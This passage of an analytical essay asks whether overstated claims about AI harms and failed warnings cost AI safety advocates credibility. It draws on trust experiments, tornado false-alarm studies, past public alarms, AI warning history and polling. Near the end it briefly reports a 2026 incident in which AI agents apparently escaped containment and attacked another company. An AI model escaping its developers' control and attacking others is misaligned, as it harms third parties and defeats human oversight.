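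The other participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems that either did or did not describe the systems in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to their answers on almost every question, including how much responsibility they assigned to the AI system itself. A phrase like "the AI decided to delete the environment", as reporters wrote about Amazon's outage, may therefore shift less blame than critics fear. However, participants read the articles in a single session, so the experiment cannot rule out a slow effect from years of reading such language.

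*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speaker, and an audience with a median starting estimate of 50% is unlikely to resemble the public.

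None of these participants learned afterwards that any of the material was exaggerated. The experiments show that alarming material about AI can change opinions quickly, which supports part of the fourth premise, that there is some urgency to gain. They don't show how long the gain lasts or how a correction would affect it.

Some campaigners have drawn a different lesson from message testing. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that concern rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and public opinion, so they have practical experience but also an interest in the answer.

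If advocates follow this advice, they will make more claims about harms AI has already caused and fewer forecasts. A statement that AI has already destroyed jobs may persuade more people than a warning about extinction, but journalists can check it now against payroll data. The most persuasive messages may therefore also be the ones in which over-attribution is easiest to expose.

### The missing experiment

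No published experiment seems to have shown people a claim that AI caused a particular harm, retracted or corrected it, and then measured whether they believed the same author's next warning. Studies of AI warnings usually measure other outcomes. For example, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on whether specific warnings about chatbots' health advice work better than a generic disclaimer. It measures trust in the chatbot and people's confidence in deciding when to rely on it, rather than trust in whoever wrote the warning.

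Researchers could tell half of the participants that an AI error delayed a patient's cancer diagnosis, and the other half that the hospital's AI tool may have contributed to the delay. Some people in each group would then learn that an inquiry had traced the delay to a missed scan, caused by an old address in the hospital's database. Everyone would then read a new, well-supported warning about AI and rate how much they believed it.

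The most useful variation would change who gives the second warning. In almost all of the experiments on confidence, participants judge the same person who made the mistake. The argument about over-attribution depends on the damage spreading, so that a newspaper's exaggeration makes people doubt an uninvolved AI safety researcher. This could happen if audiences think of "people who warn about AI" as one group. A careful researcher could instead gain from the contrast, as the cautious witness did when his rating rose from 3.79 to 4.10 after the mistake was revealed.

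Sample size would be the main difficulty. Researchers would need about 136 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Batteux's (*d* = 0.34). Damage that spreads to other speakers is probably smaller. Detecting a *d* of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total, which is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for either of their first two experiments.

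### Outside the laboratory

In experiments, every participant learns about the mistake, whereas in ordinary life a correction may reach only some of the people who saw the original claim. If an exposed exaggeration lowers trust by 0.34 standard deviations and one reader in ten hears of the exposure, the average loss across all readers is 0.034 standard deviations. But the readers who hear of it may have disproportionate influence if they are journalists or legislative staff.

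Most participants also encountered an invented speaker only once. They had no history with the witness or the government's representative, so one mistake made up much of what they knew about the speaker. Someone who has followed an AI researcher for ten years knows much more about that person and should change their mind less after a single error. Repeated errors could have a larger effect, since a reader who has caught the same campaigner exaggerating five times may stop listening altogether. The road-salting game comes closest to testing the effect of repeated errors, but its students were judging a decision aid rather than a person with a cause.

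The delays were also short. Batteux's participants read the announcement and the contradiction within minutes of each other, and imagined that a week had passed between them. Over a real week, some would have forgotten how certain the announcement had been, and the penalty for certainty might have shrunk. Others might have arranged a vaccination or repeated the figure to their families, and felt more let down.

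Finally, most of these studies recorded what people said they believed or would do. Two were partial exceptions, since the people choosing a partner had a prize at stake and the climate participants worked to have real trees planted. In the climate study, the alarming message made people much more willing to share information but did not lead to more trees. Ratings of trust in an advocate may be an equally poor guide to whether people donate, vote or write to a legislator after her next warning.

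## False alarms and failed warnings outside AI

Weather forecasters issue warnings to the public and record how many prove false, so researchers can study how false alarms affect sheltering and deaths as well as ratings of trust. American tornado warnings provide the best data. Large public warnings, such as those about swine flu in 1976 or computer failures in 2000, are harder to learn from because each happened only once, but they went wrong in more varied ways.

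### Three in four tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. It uses two measures to score its forecasters:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

probability of detection = correct warnings / (correct warnings + missed tornadoes)

About 75% of tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters can lower that figure by warning only when they are more certain, but they then miss more tornadoes. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, a survey found that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised, and forecasters began to focus on reducing false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from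 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. For every 100 tornadoes, that means roughly 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes that strike without warning, although some of those are very weak.

This trade is worthwhile only if false alarms make people less likely to respond. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in tornado casualty records from 1986 to 2004. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they report that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

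The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods, so it is unlikely to depend on one particular definition. But casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have flimsier housing or more tornadoes at night, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined trust as a possible link between false alarms and casualties. An earlier conference version (2013) describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Their impressions of accuracy partly reflected the actual record in their area. This is consistent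 with a cry-wolf effect, but people who already distrust a government agency may also rate its warnings as inaccurate, and people may respond differently to a real warning than to a hypothetical one.

### What people did, and what they believed

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households within a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 to ask what people had done, and completed 804 interviews. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties with higher false alarm ratios over the previous three years. Each additional 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. If 60% of people act in a county with a ratio of 60%, the model predicts that about 50% would act in an otherwise similar county with a ratio of 80%.

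Yet people did not seem to know their county's false alarm ratio. When asked to rate how common false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the official ratio did not predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict whether people took action.

One reason for the gap is that nobody tells the public when a warning has officially failed. People also use the term "false alarm" differently. When asked to define it, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give, and a few of them thought the forecasters were lying. About 7% meant a test or a malfunctioning siren. Someone who sheltered from a violent storm may consider the warning correct even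 if no tornado formed, while the official statistics count it as a false alarm.

It is puzzling that false alarms should change people's behaviour without changing their opinion of how common false alarms are. People may learn from experience without keeping count. The study's design may also have contributed to the finding. The 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so the study compares just 17 false-alarm ratios. One county had a tornado near the top of the strength scale and another had none. If the storms looked less threatening in the counties with high ratios, residents there had a good reason not to shelter. The response rate was 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

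### Why the surveys disagree

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people respond less to tornado warnings. The study surveyed about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched them to county records. On average, respondents thought 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87%. Almost a third lived in counties where every tornado warning of the previous five years had been a false alarm. The correlation between the perceived and actual false alarm ratios was practically zero.

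The actual ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and these surveys were large enough for that result to conflict with the earlier survey's. The following comparison puts both sets of published coefficients on the same scale.

| Data | Change in odds of acting for a false alarm ratio 10 points higher | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
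| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The intervals barely touch, though the first is probably too narrow because it is based on so few counties. The studies also differ in several ways. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people around the country about a storm in the past few weeks, before most Americans received warnings on their phones. Lim and colleagues covered one region, asked about events that people may have partly forgotten, and counted collecting supplies as action. False-alarm ratios in the South-east are also so high that residents may have become used to them, so a rise from 80% to 90% could matter less than a rise from 40% to 50%.

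Surprisingly, people in the 2016 surveys who thought false alarms were *more* common were slightly more likely to have acted, as were people who thought warnings were more accurate. The same person can hold both views if they pay close attention to the weather, receive many warnings and remember the correct ones as well as the false ones. The question about false alarms may therefore have measured attention more than distrust.

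About 58% of the same people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, and 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings. Their main emotion was relief, and they reported no more anger than during the warning itself. Lim and colleagues conclude that an undecided forecaster should issue the warning.

The casualty records deserve more weight than the surveys because they don't depend on people's memories. Together, the studies suggest that a long run of false alarms does some harm, of uncertain size, and that opinion surveys may fail to detect it. That agrees with the road-salting experiment, where more false alarms moderately reduced compliance.

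### Tired of real alarms

People can also stop responding when the danger is real. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study which found that public alerts prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first months of the war, but became less effective over time. Ukrainians had plenty of evidence that the threat from Russian missiles was real, but they may have been unable to keep interrupting their lives to respond.

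*Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov et al., 2025) found that during Chile's deadly wildfires of February 2024, the number of phones connected in warned areas fell by about 80% within an hour and a half of the first alert. The first alert of the next day had no visible effect. The researchers suggest alert fatigue as the reason, but many of the people who could leave had presumably already left.

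False alarms can also come from malfunctions. In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably wrong. She could not attribute the false alarms to a forecaster's caution, because nobody had weighed any evidence before they sounded.

Tornado warnings are a poor model for false claims that AI caused a harm. A tornado warning is a forecast, so it can be justified even when no tornado follows, and the public soon learns whether one did. But people who read a false claim that an AI tool caused a missed scan may never learn that it was wrong.

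### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The federal government decided to vaccinate the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes how officials at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) thought that unnecessary spending would be easier to bear than unnecessary deaths. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and in December officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

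The forecast was mainly unlucky, since officials had said only that a pandemic was possible. The decision to start vaccinating is harder to defend. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine, which would have let officials wait for a second outbreak before vaccinating. Sencer and Millar reply that the virus might have spread faster than officials could vaccinate people. Their account is not neutral, because Sencer was the CDC director and lost his job over the affair.

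People also made two claims that the vaccine had caused harm, and one was false. Soon after the programme began, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had killed them, but the coverage was so intense that the newsreader Walter Cronkite rebuked other journalists on air. With millions of old people getting vaccinated, some were bound to die soon afterwards by coincidence.

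The claim about Guillain-Barré syndrome had much better support. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports preliminary figures of about seven times the usual rate among vaccinated people. A risk ratio of 7 gives a fraction of attributable risk of 0.86, so the vaccine probably caused most of those cases. The cases were still rare, and *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 among 45 million. In a real pandemic, the vaccine's benefit would have been far greater than this harm.

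UPI (2009) reported that historians believe the affair produced an enduring backlash against mass vaccination. But the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, whom the new health secretary had commissioned to study it, thought that the effect on the general public was small and might even turn out to be positive, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1978). They admitted that nobody had good information. They found, however, that journalists, doctors and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a fiasco.

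If they were right, credibility was lost mainly among the people who decide whether to fund the next programme. But nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the pandemic not arriving and how much from the vaccine's side effect or the false reports of deaths. The false reports are the closest parallel to over-attributing harm to AI, and their known damage was to the vaccine and its makers' reputation for safety. It is not known whether readers trusted the newspapers less.

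### Swine flu in 2009

A different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, though a milder one than health officials had feared. British planners had prepared for a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the country recorded 457. Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of declaring a pandemic to please vaccine manufacturers, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly condemned the WHO's secrecy in June 2010. In 2011, an independent committee chaired by Fineberg reported finding no evidence of commercial influence on the decision. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for removing a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from an online description of pandemics without explaining why.

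The British planning figure was an estimate of how bad the pandemic might get, so the low death toll did not prove it wrong. The figure could still mislead readers if a newspaper printed it as a prediction. The belief that the pandemic was a false alarm was also partly mistaken. The WHO's count of about 18,500 deaths included only laboratory-confirmed cases, and researchers later estimated the true number at between 150,000 and 575,000.

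Adrian Bangerter and colleagues surveyed the same 602 Swiss people in spring 2009 and again a year later, and found less trust in almost every institution they asked about. Without a control group, they couldn't show why. In France, only 8% of the population got the H1N1 vaccine. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* links the low uptake to controversy over alarmist communication, cost, conflicts of interest and the vaccine's safety. Family doctors also felt left out because the health ministry had sent people to special vaccination centres. Alarmism may therefore have been a small part of the problem.

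The committee found no evidence for the accusation that drug companies had caused the declaration, but the WHO had made the accusation easier to believe by hiding who its advisers were.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

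That conclusion leaves out the effect of the repairs. Engineers had set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and watched some of them fail, which is more direct evidence of what would have happened without the repairs than most attribution claims have. A few faults also remained. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

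Sceptics of the Y2K repairs had a fair argument. Countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that it would have been cheaper to fix many systems after they broke. Defenders of the repairs point out that these countries relied less on old mainframes and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere. Both sides may be right about different systems, since repairs to a bank's central records could have been essential even if checking every office photocopier was a waste.

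Some warnings were exaggerated, including predictions that society would collapse. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. Programmers who had warned of specific faults got little credit for fixing them, but there seems to be no good survey of whether people trusted those programmers less afterwards.

Y2K most resembles over-attribution in how people explain it afterward. "The repairs prevented a catastrophe" and "the problem was never real" are both causal claims, and the uneventful New Year's Day of 2000 is poor evidence for either. AI developers who fix a dangerous fault before release will face the same difficulty, because an absence of harm will be poor evidence that the fix was needed.

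### Emails and glaciers

In November 2009 someone published more than a thousand emails taken from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails proved fraud, citing one about a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements that had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Several inquiries found no fabrication, but one, led by Sir Muir Russell, found that a graph on the cover of a 1999 report was misleading because it did not explain how the researchers had joined the two kinds of data. The Russell inquiry also criticised the researchers for resisting requests for information.

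The IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview, and no scientific study supported it. When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm about the glaciers, the IPCC's chairman called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010, the panel expressed regret for the mistake. People could show that the forecast was baseless without waiting until 2035, and in that respect it resembles the 80% figure for AI and ransomware.

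Two groups of American researchers measured how trust changed and got different results. Anthony Leiserowitz, Edward Maibach and colleagues found that the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source on global warming fell from 83% in 2008 to 74% around New Year 2010. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Under a third of the public had heard about the emails, and about half of those said the story had made them trust scientists less. The glacier error cannot explain the fall, because the survey was done before that story came out.

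Jon Krosnick's group at Stanford found no fall in trust. In its surveys, 68% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2008, 70% in 2009 and 71% in June 2010. Only 9% both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and the equivalent figure for the IPCC's mistakes was 13%.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the questions were worded and when they were asked, since the Stanford researchers asked theirs six months later. Any damage to belief in warming itself was temporary. In the surveys by Leiserowitz and Maibach's group, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% at the start of 2010, then recovered to 61% by June and 70% by late 2012. A recession and a cold winter probably contributed to the drop.

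So an exposed error in one of the world's most prominent scientific reports had, at most, a modest effect on the general public. Climate scientists had decades of other work to support their credibility, and a small organisation that warns about AI would have much less. The emails also show that a source can lose trust without making a false claim. Most of the people who turned against the researchers believed an accusation of fraud that the inquiries rejected.

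### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, began predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. Other scientists considered his method unreliable, and officials wanted to calm the public. On 31 March 2009 a government commission of experts met in the city. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine.

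Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

Experts on the commission had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. That was defensible, because most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake. The claim about energy was wrong, because small earthquakes release far too little to make a large one less likely, and a swarm slightly raises the short-term risk. It would have been accurate to say that the danger was low but higher than usual, and that people in weak buildings might want to sleep elsewhere.

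Many local families traditionally went outdoors after a strong tremor. Two tremors struck in the hours before the earthquake, and relatives of the dead testified that their families had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but shortened his sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed these rulings a year later.

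The prosecutors had to show that each victim would have left the house that night without the reassurance. Testimony about what a family had done after earlier tremors is reasonable evidence for this. Showing that the reassurance was false and that 309 people then died would not have been enough.

Officials became more willing to risk a false alarm. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, they warned residents that another might follow. Thousands of people spent the night outside their homes, but no large earthquake came.

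## Whether AI safety warnings have lost credibility

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf, meaning that past warnings were false alarms and that audiences have stopped listening as a result. Anyone can check the first claim against what was written at the time. Checking the second requires evidence about trust in the people who gave the warnings, but pollsters usually ask about trust in other people.

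### A model "too dangerous to release"

The usual first example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed ordinary fears, such as misleading news articles, online impersonation and spam. It withheld the full model but described this as an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision" and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Many people remember the company calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in the announcement.

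MIT Technology Review reports that the version of GPT-2 OpenAI released that February was 8% of the full size. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, when it said that misuse or a partner's findings might still change its plans for the full model. It released the full model nine months after the announcement. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

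The harm feared from GPT-2 did not visibly follow. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model was harmless, because the public did not have the full version for most of that time. But other groups had released larger models since August, so I think the precaution was probably unnecessary. Still, it had few drawbacks, and OpenAI had never predicted a catastrophe.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who study language processing reacted largely negatively to the GPT-2 announcement, and that some accused OpenAI of only wanting media attention. The announcement did end its policy discussion with a job advertisement.

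### Letters without dates, and forecasts with them

The open letters of 2023 contain few claims that could turn out to be false. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not say when this might happen or how likely it was. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, also without giving a date or probability.

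No leading lab paused, and no catastrophe followed within six months. The signatories of the first letter wanted the time to write safety rules and had not predicted a catastrophe in that period, so its absence does not count against them. Critics can fairly reply that readers would infer from a demand to stop "immediately" that the danger was close. A warning without a date also can never add to its author's record, because nobody can say when it has come true or failed.

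Some proposals for regulation look worse in hindsight than the letters do. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the withdrawal of any that developers could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and it did no known catastrophic harm. Regulating a small risk can be sensible, so proposing regulation is not the same as predicting disaster, but such a low threshold makes the people who chose it look alarmist.

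In late 2024, a writer sympathetic to AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. She received none that met her standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them shared her views, so it was a weak search. Still, the accusers she had read did not cite any either, although a good example would have helped their case.

At least one warning comes close to being a clear false alarm. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most, and said he was not crying wolf. The ten years passed without anything most people would call an AI disaster, although "seriously dangerous" is vague enough to argue about. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most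 pessimistic writers on AI, expected in 2001 that his own institute would build superhuman AI by about 2010. That was a hope rather than a warning, but it is a reason to treat his later judgements about timing with care.

The dates in other forecasts have not yet passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Changing a forecast is not a failure in itself. Someone who moves a date from 2027 to 2030 because progress was slow probably set the first date too early, but revising it was better than keeping it.

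The record of AI safety warnings contains some bad forecasts and premature proposals, but few clear false alarms. This is not very reassuring, because many of the warnings were too vague to be proven wrong.

### Warnings as marketing

Another group of critics thinks the warnings are advertisements. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in a 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, that AI companies use talk of extinction to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Hanna and Bender want policy to address harms such as wrongful arrests and wage theft.

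The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that the public is distracted in this way, but they did not test regulators or funders. The evidence for those groups is only indirect. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted $0.57 million over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and in August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November concerned subjects related to extinction. Both kinds of concern could have grown together in 2023, when all AI policy was getting more attention.

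The charge that safety warnings are marketing returned in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Marcus writes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release, then released it two months later with some guardrails. He points out that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement later joined Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and calls their method "scare, hype, release". Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, summarises this view by comparing the company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares.

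Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, objects more specifically that the thousands of previously unknown flaws Mythos found do not show a new capability. Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found over 500. But on the benchmark he cites, Opus scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, so Mythos failed about half as many tasks, and an improvement that large is a reason for concern even if the capability is not new.

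Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to want independent evidence, but neither that motive nor the later release shows that the warning was false. Mythos could have been too dangerous to release at first and acceptable later if software makers used the two months to repair flaws, or if the guardrails block dangerous requests. To judge whether it was, outsiders would need to know how many flaws remained and how well the guardrails work. Marcus also remarks that the world has not ended, but this has little bearing on a warning about software security. In April, he had concluded in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown* that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation, though not an immediate threat.

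The theory that warnings are meant to raise AI companies' share prices fits company announcements better than it fits the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute does not sell a model, and the pause it requested would have stopped the labs' most valuable work. Campaign groups do need donations, which gives them a different reason to sound alarming.

### What 2026 changed

In 2023, some people who took the extinction risk seriously worried that their warnings had succeeded too early. Shortly after the open letters, one of them wrote that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the alarm would start to look silly by about 2028 and embarrass the politicians who had supported it. Those politicians would then be hardest to persuade just as the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep improving in obvious ways, so nobody would think the concern had been foolish. A third group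 expected those improvements to make AI look useful and harmless, which would hurt the credibility of those who had given the warnings even if they were right.

Rapid progress has so far made the scenario in the note less likely. The Hugging Face intrusion has too, because sceptics had often dismissed that kind of behaviour as science fiction. The intrusion supports warnings that developers may fail to contain their systems, but given the agents' apparent motive, it lends much less support to warnings about extinction.

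Campaigners quickly found a use for the Hugging Face incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on safety messages shown to focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women that July and August. A story appealed to all the groups if it began with current problems such as lost jobs, moved on to the incident and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and people who like a message may not believe it a month later.

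An earlier forum discussion, *Should we cry "wolf"?*, considered how to treat incidents like this. Suppose the shepherds see a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they shout "wolf", the villagers will expect a large one and may not come next time, but if they stay silent, everyone may get used to small wolves and then to bigger ones. One participant suggested describing each incident in detail and explaining how it relates to the larger risk. For the Hugging Face incident, that means reporting both that the agents escaped and attacked another company and what they were apparently trying to do.

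The incidents also helped those who deny that the warnings amount to crying wolf, since they can now cite real events as well as the shortage of failed predictions. Either position could still turn out to be wrong. It is not yet 2028, and the writer who searched for false predictions accepted that the accusation would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

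### Whose credibility has fallen

Americans are worried about AI. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

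These answers suggest that the public still believes in the danger. But people can agree with a warning without trusting whoever gives it. For example, an illustrator who has lost commissions may fear AI without having heard of any campaigner.

There is much more evidence about trust in companies, and most of it shows distrust or dislike. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons viewed such companies negatively. The evidence that trust has declined is weaker. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. That question was about all businesses, not just AI developers.

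Governments and the press, which might check AI companies' claims, are trusted no more than the companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust (trust minus distrust) in institutions' use of AI. AI companies scored −14, news organisations −22, and the federal government lower still. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found such doubts in every age group. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in doubting that the government can regulate AI effectively. People in Southeast Asia, by contrast, are the most likely to trust their governments to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

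Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to measuring trust in the people who warn about AI. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, respondents most often chose AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits. One in five trusted nobody, and among people who were *very* concerned about AI's long-term effects, the figure was 30%. The institute, which paid for the survey, campaigns on AI safety, and a single survey cannot show whether trust has risen or fallen.

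People who trust "AI researchers" do not necessarily trust those who warn about extinction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were not focused on that threat. Someone who trusts university researchers may therefore be trusting people who think the warnings are overblown. Politics could also come to affect trust in the warnings. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI does not divide Americans by party, but that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

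Low trust in AI companies can make people more receptive to criticism of them. Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. But people who distrust the companies may also discount the extinction statement because company executives signed it, regardless of who else did.

Existential risk came last in every demographic group in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. This might mean that people don't believe in the risk, or equally that they believe in it but see nothing they can do about it.

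No pollster seems to have asked the same question about AI safety campaigners year after year, so claims that they have lost or kept their credibility are unsupported.

### Ninety-nine false alarms

Some people who work on AI risk argue that it would be no disgrace if most warnings about AI disasters turned out to be false alarms. If a wolf does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth tolerating for one that saves the flock, because 100 alarms together do as much harm as the wolf would have done. For the same reason, a shepherd should sound the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 1%, and one who is right 5% of the time may be sounding it too rarely.

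This assumes that the villagers respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. Suppose instead that after each false alarm they keep only 95% of their previous response:

response after n false alarms = 0.95^n

After 20 false alarms, the response falls to 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its original level. After 99, it is 0.6%, so the one true alarm prevents almost no damage. The table shows how the limit changes if every alarm still costs one unit and a true alarm prevents damage in proportion to the remaining response.

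| Response kept after each false alarm | Response left after 20 | False alarms worth one true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99 |
| 99% | 82% | 55 |
| 95% | 36% | 25 |
| 90% | 12% | 16 |
| 80% | 1% | 9 |

So the argument still holds if people respond somewhat less, but the limit drops quickly. Nobody knows which row describes warnings about AI, and even studies of tornado warnings have reached different conclusions about whether people respond less after false alarms. The table may be slightly too strict, because villagers who ignore an alarm lose no work. If the work lost to each alarm falls along with the response, the limit at 95% is 34 instead of 25.

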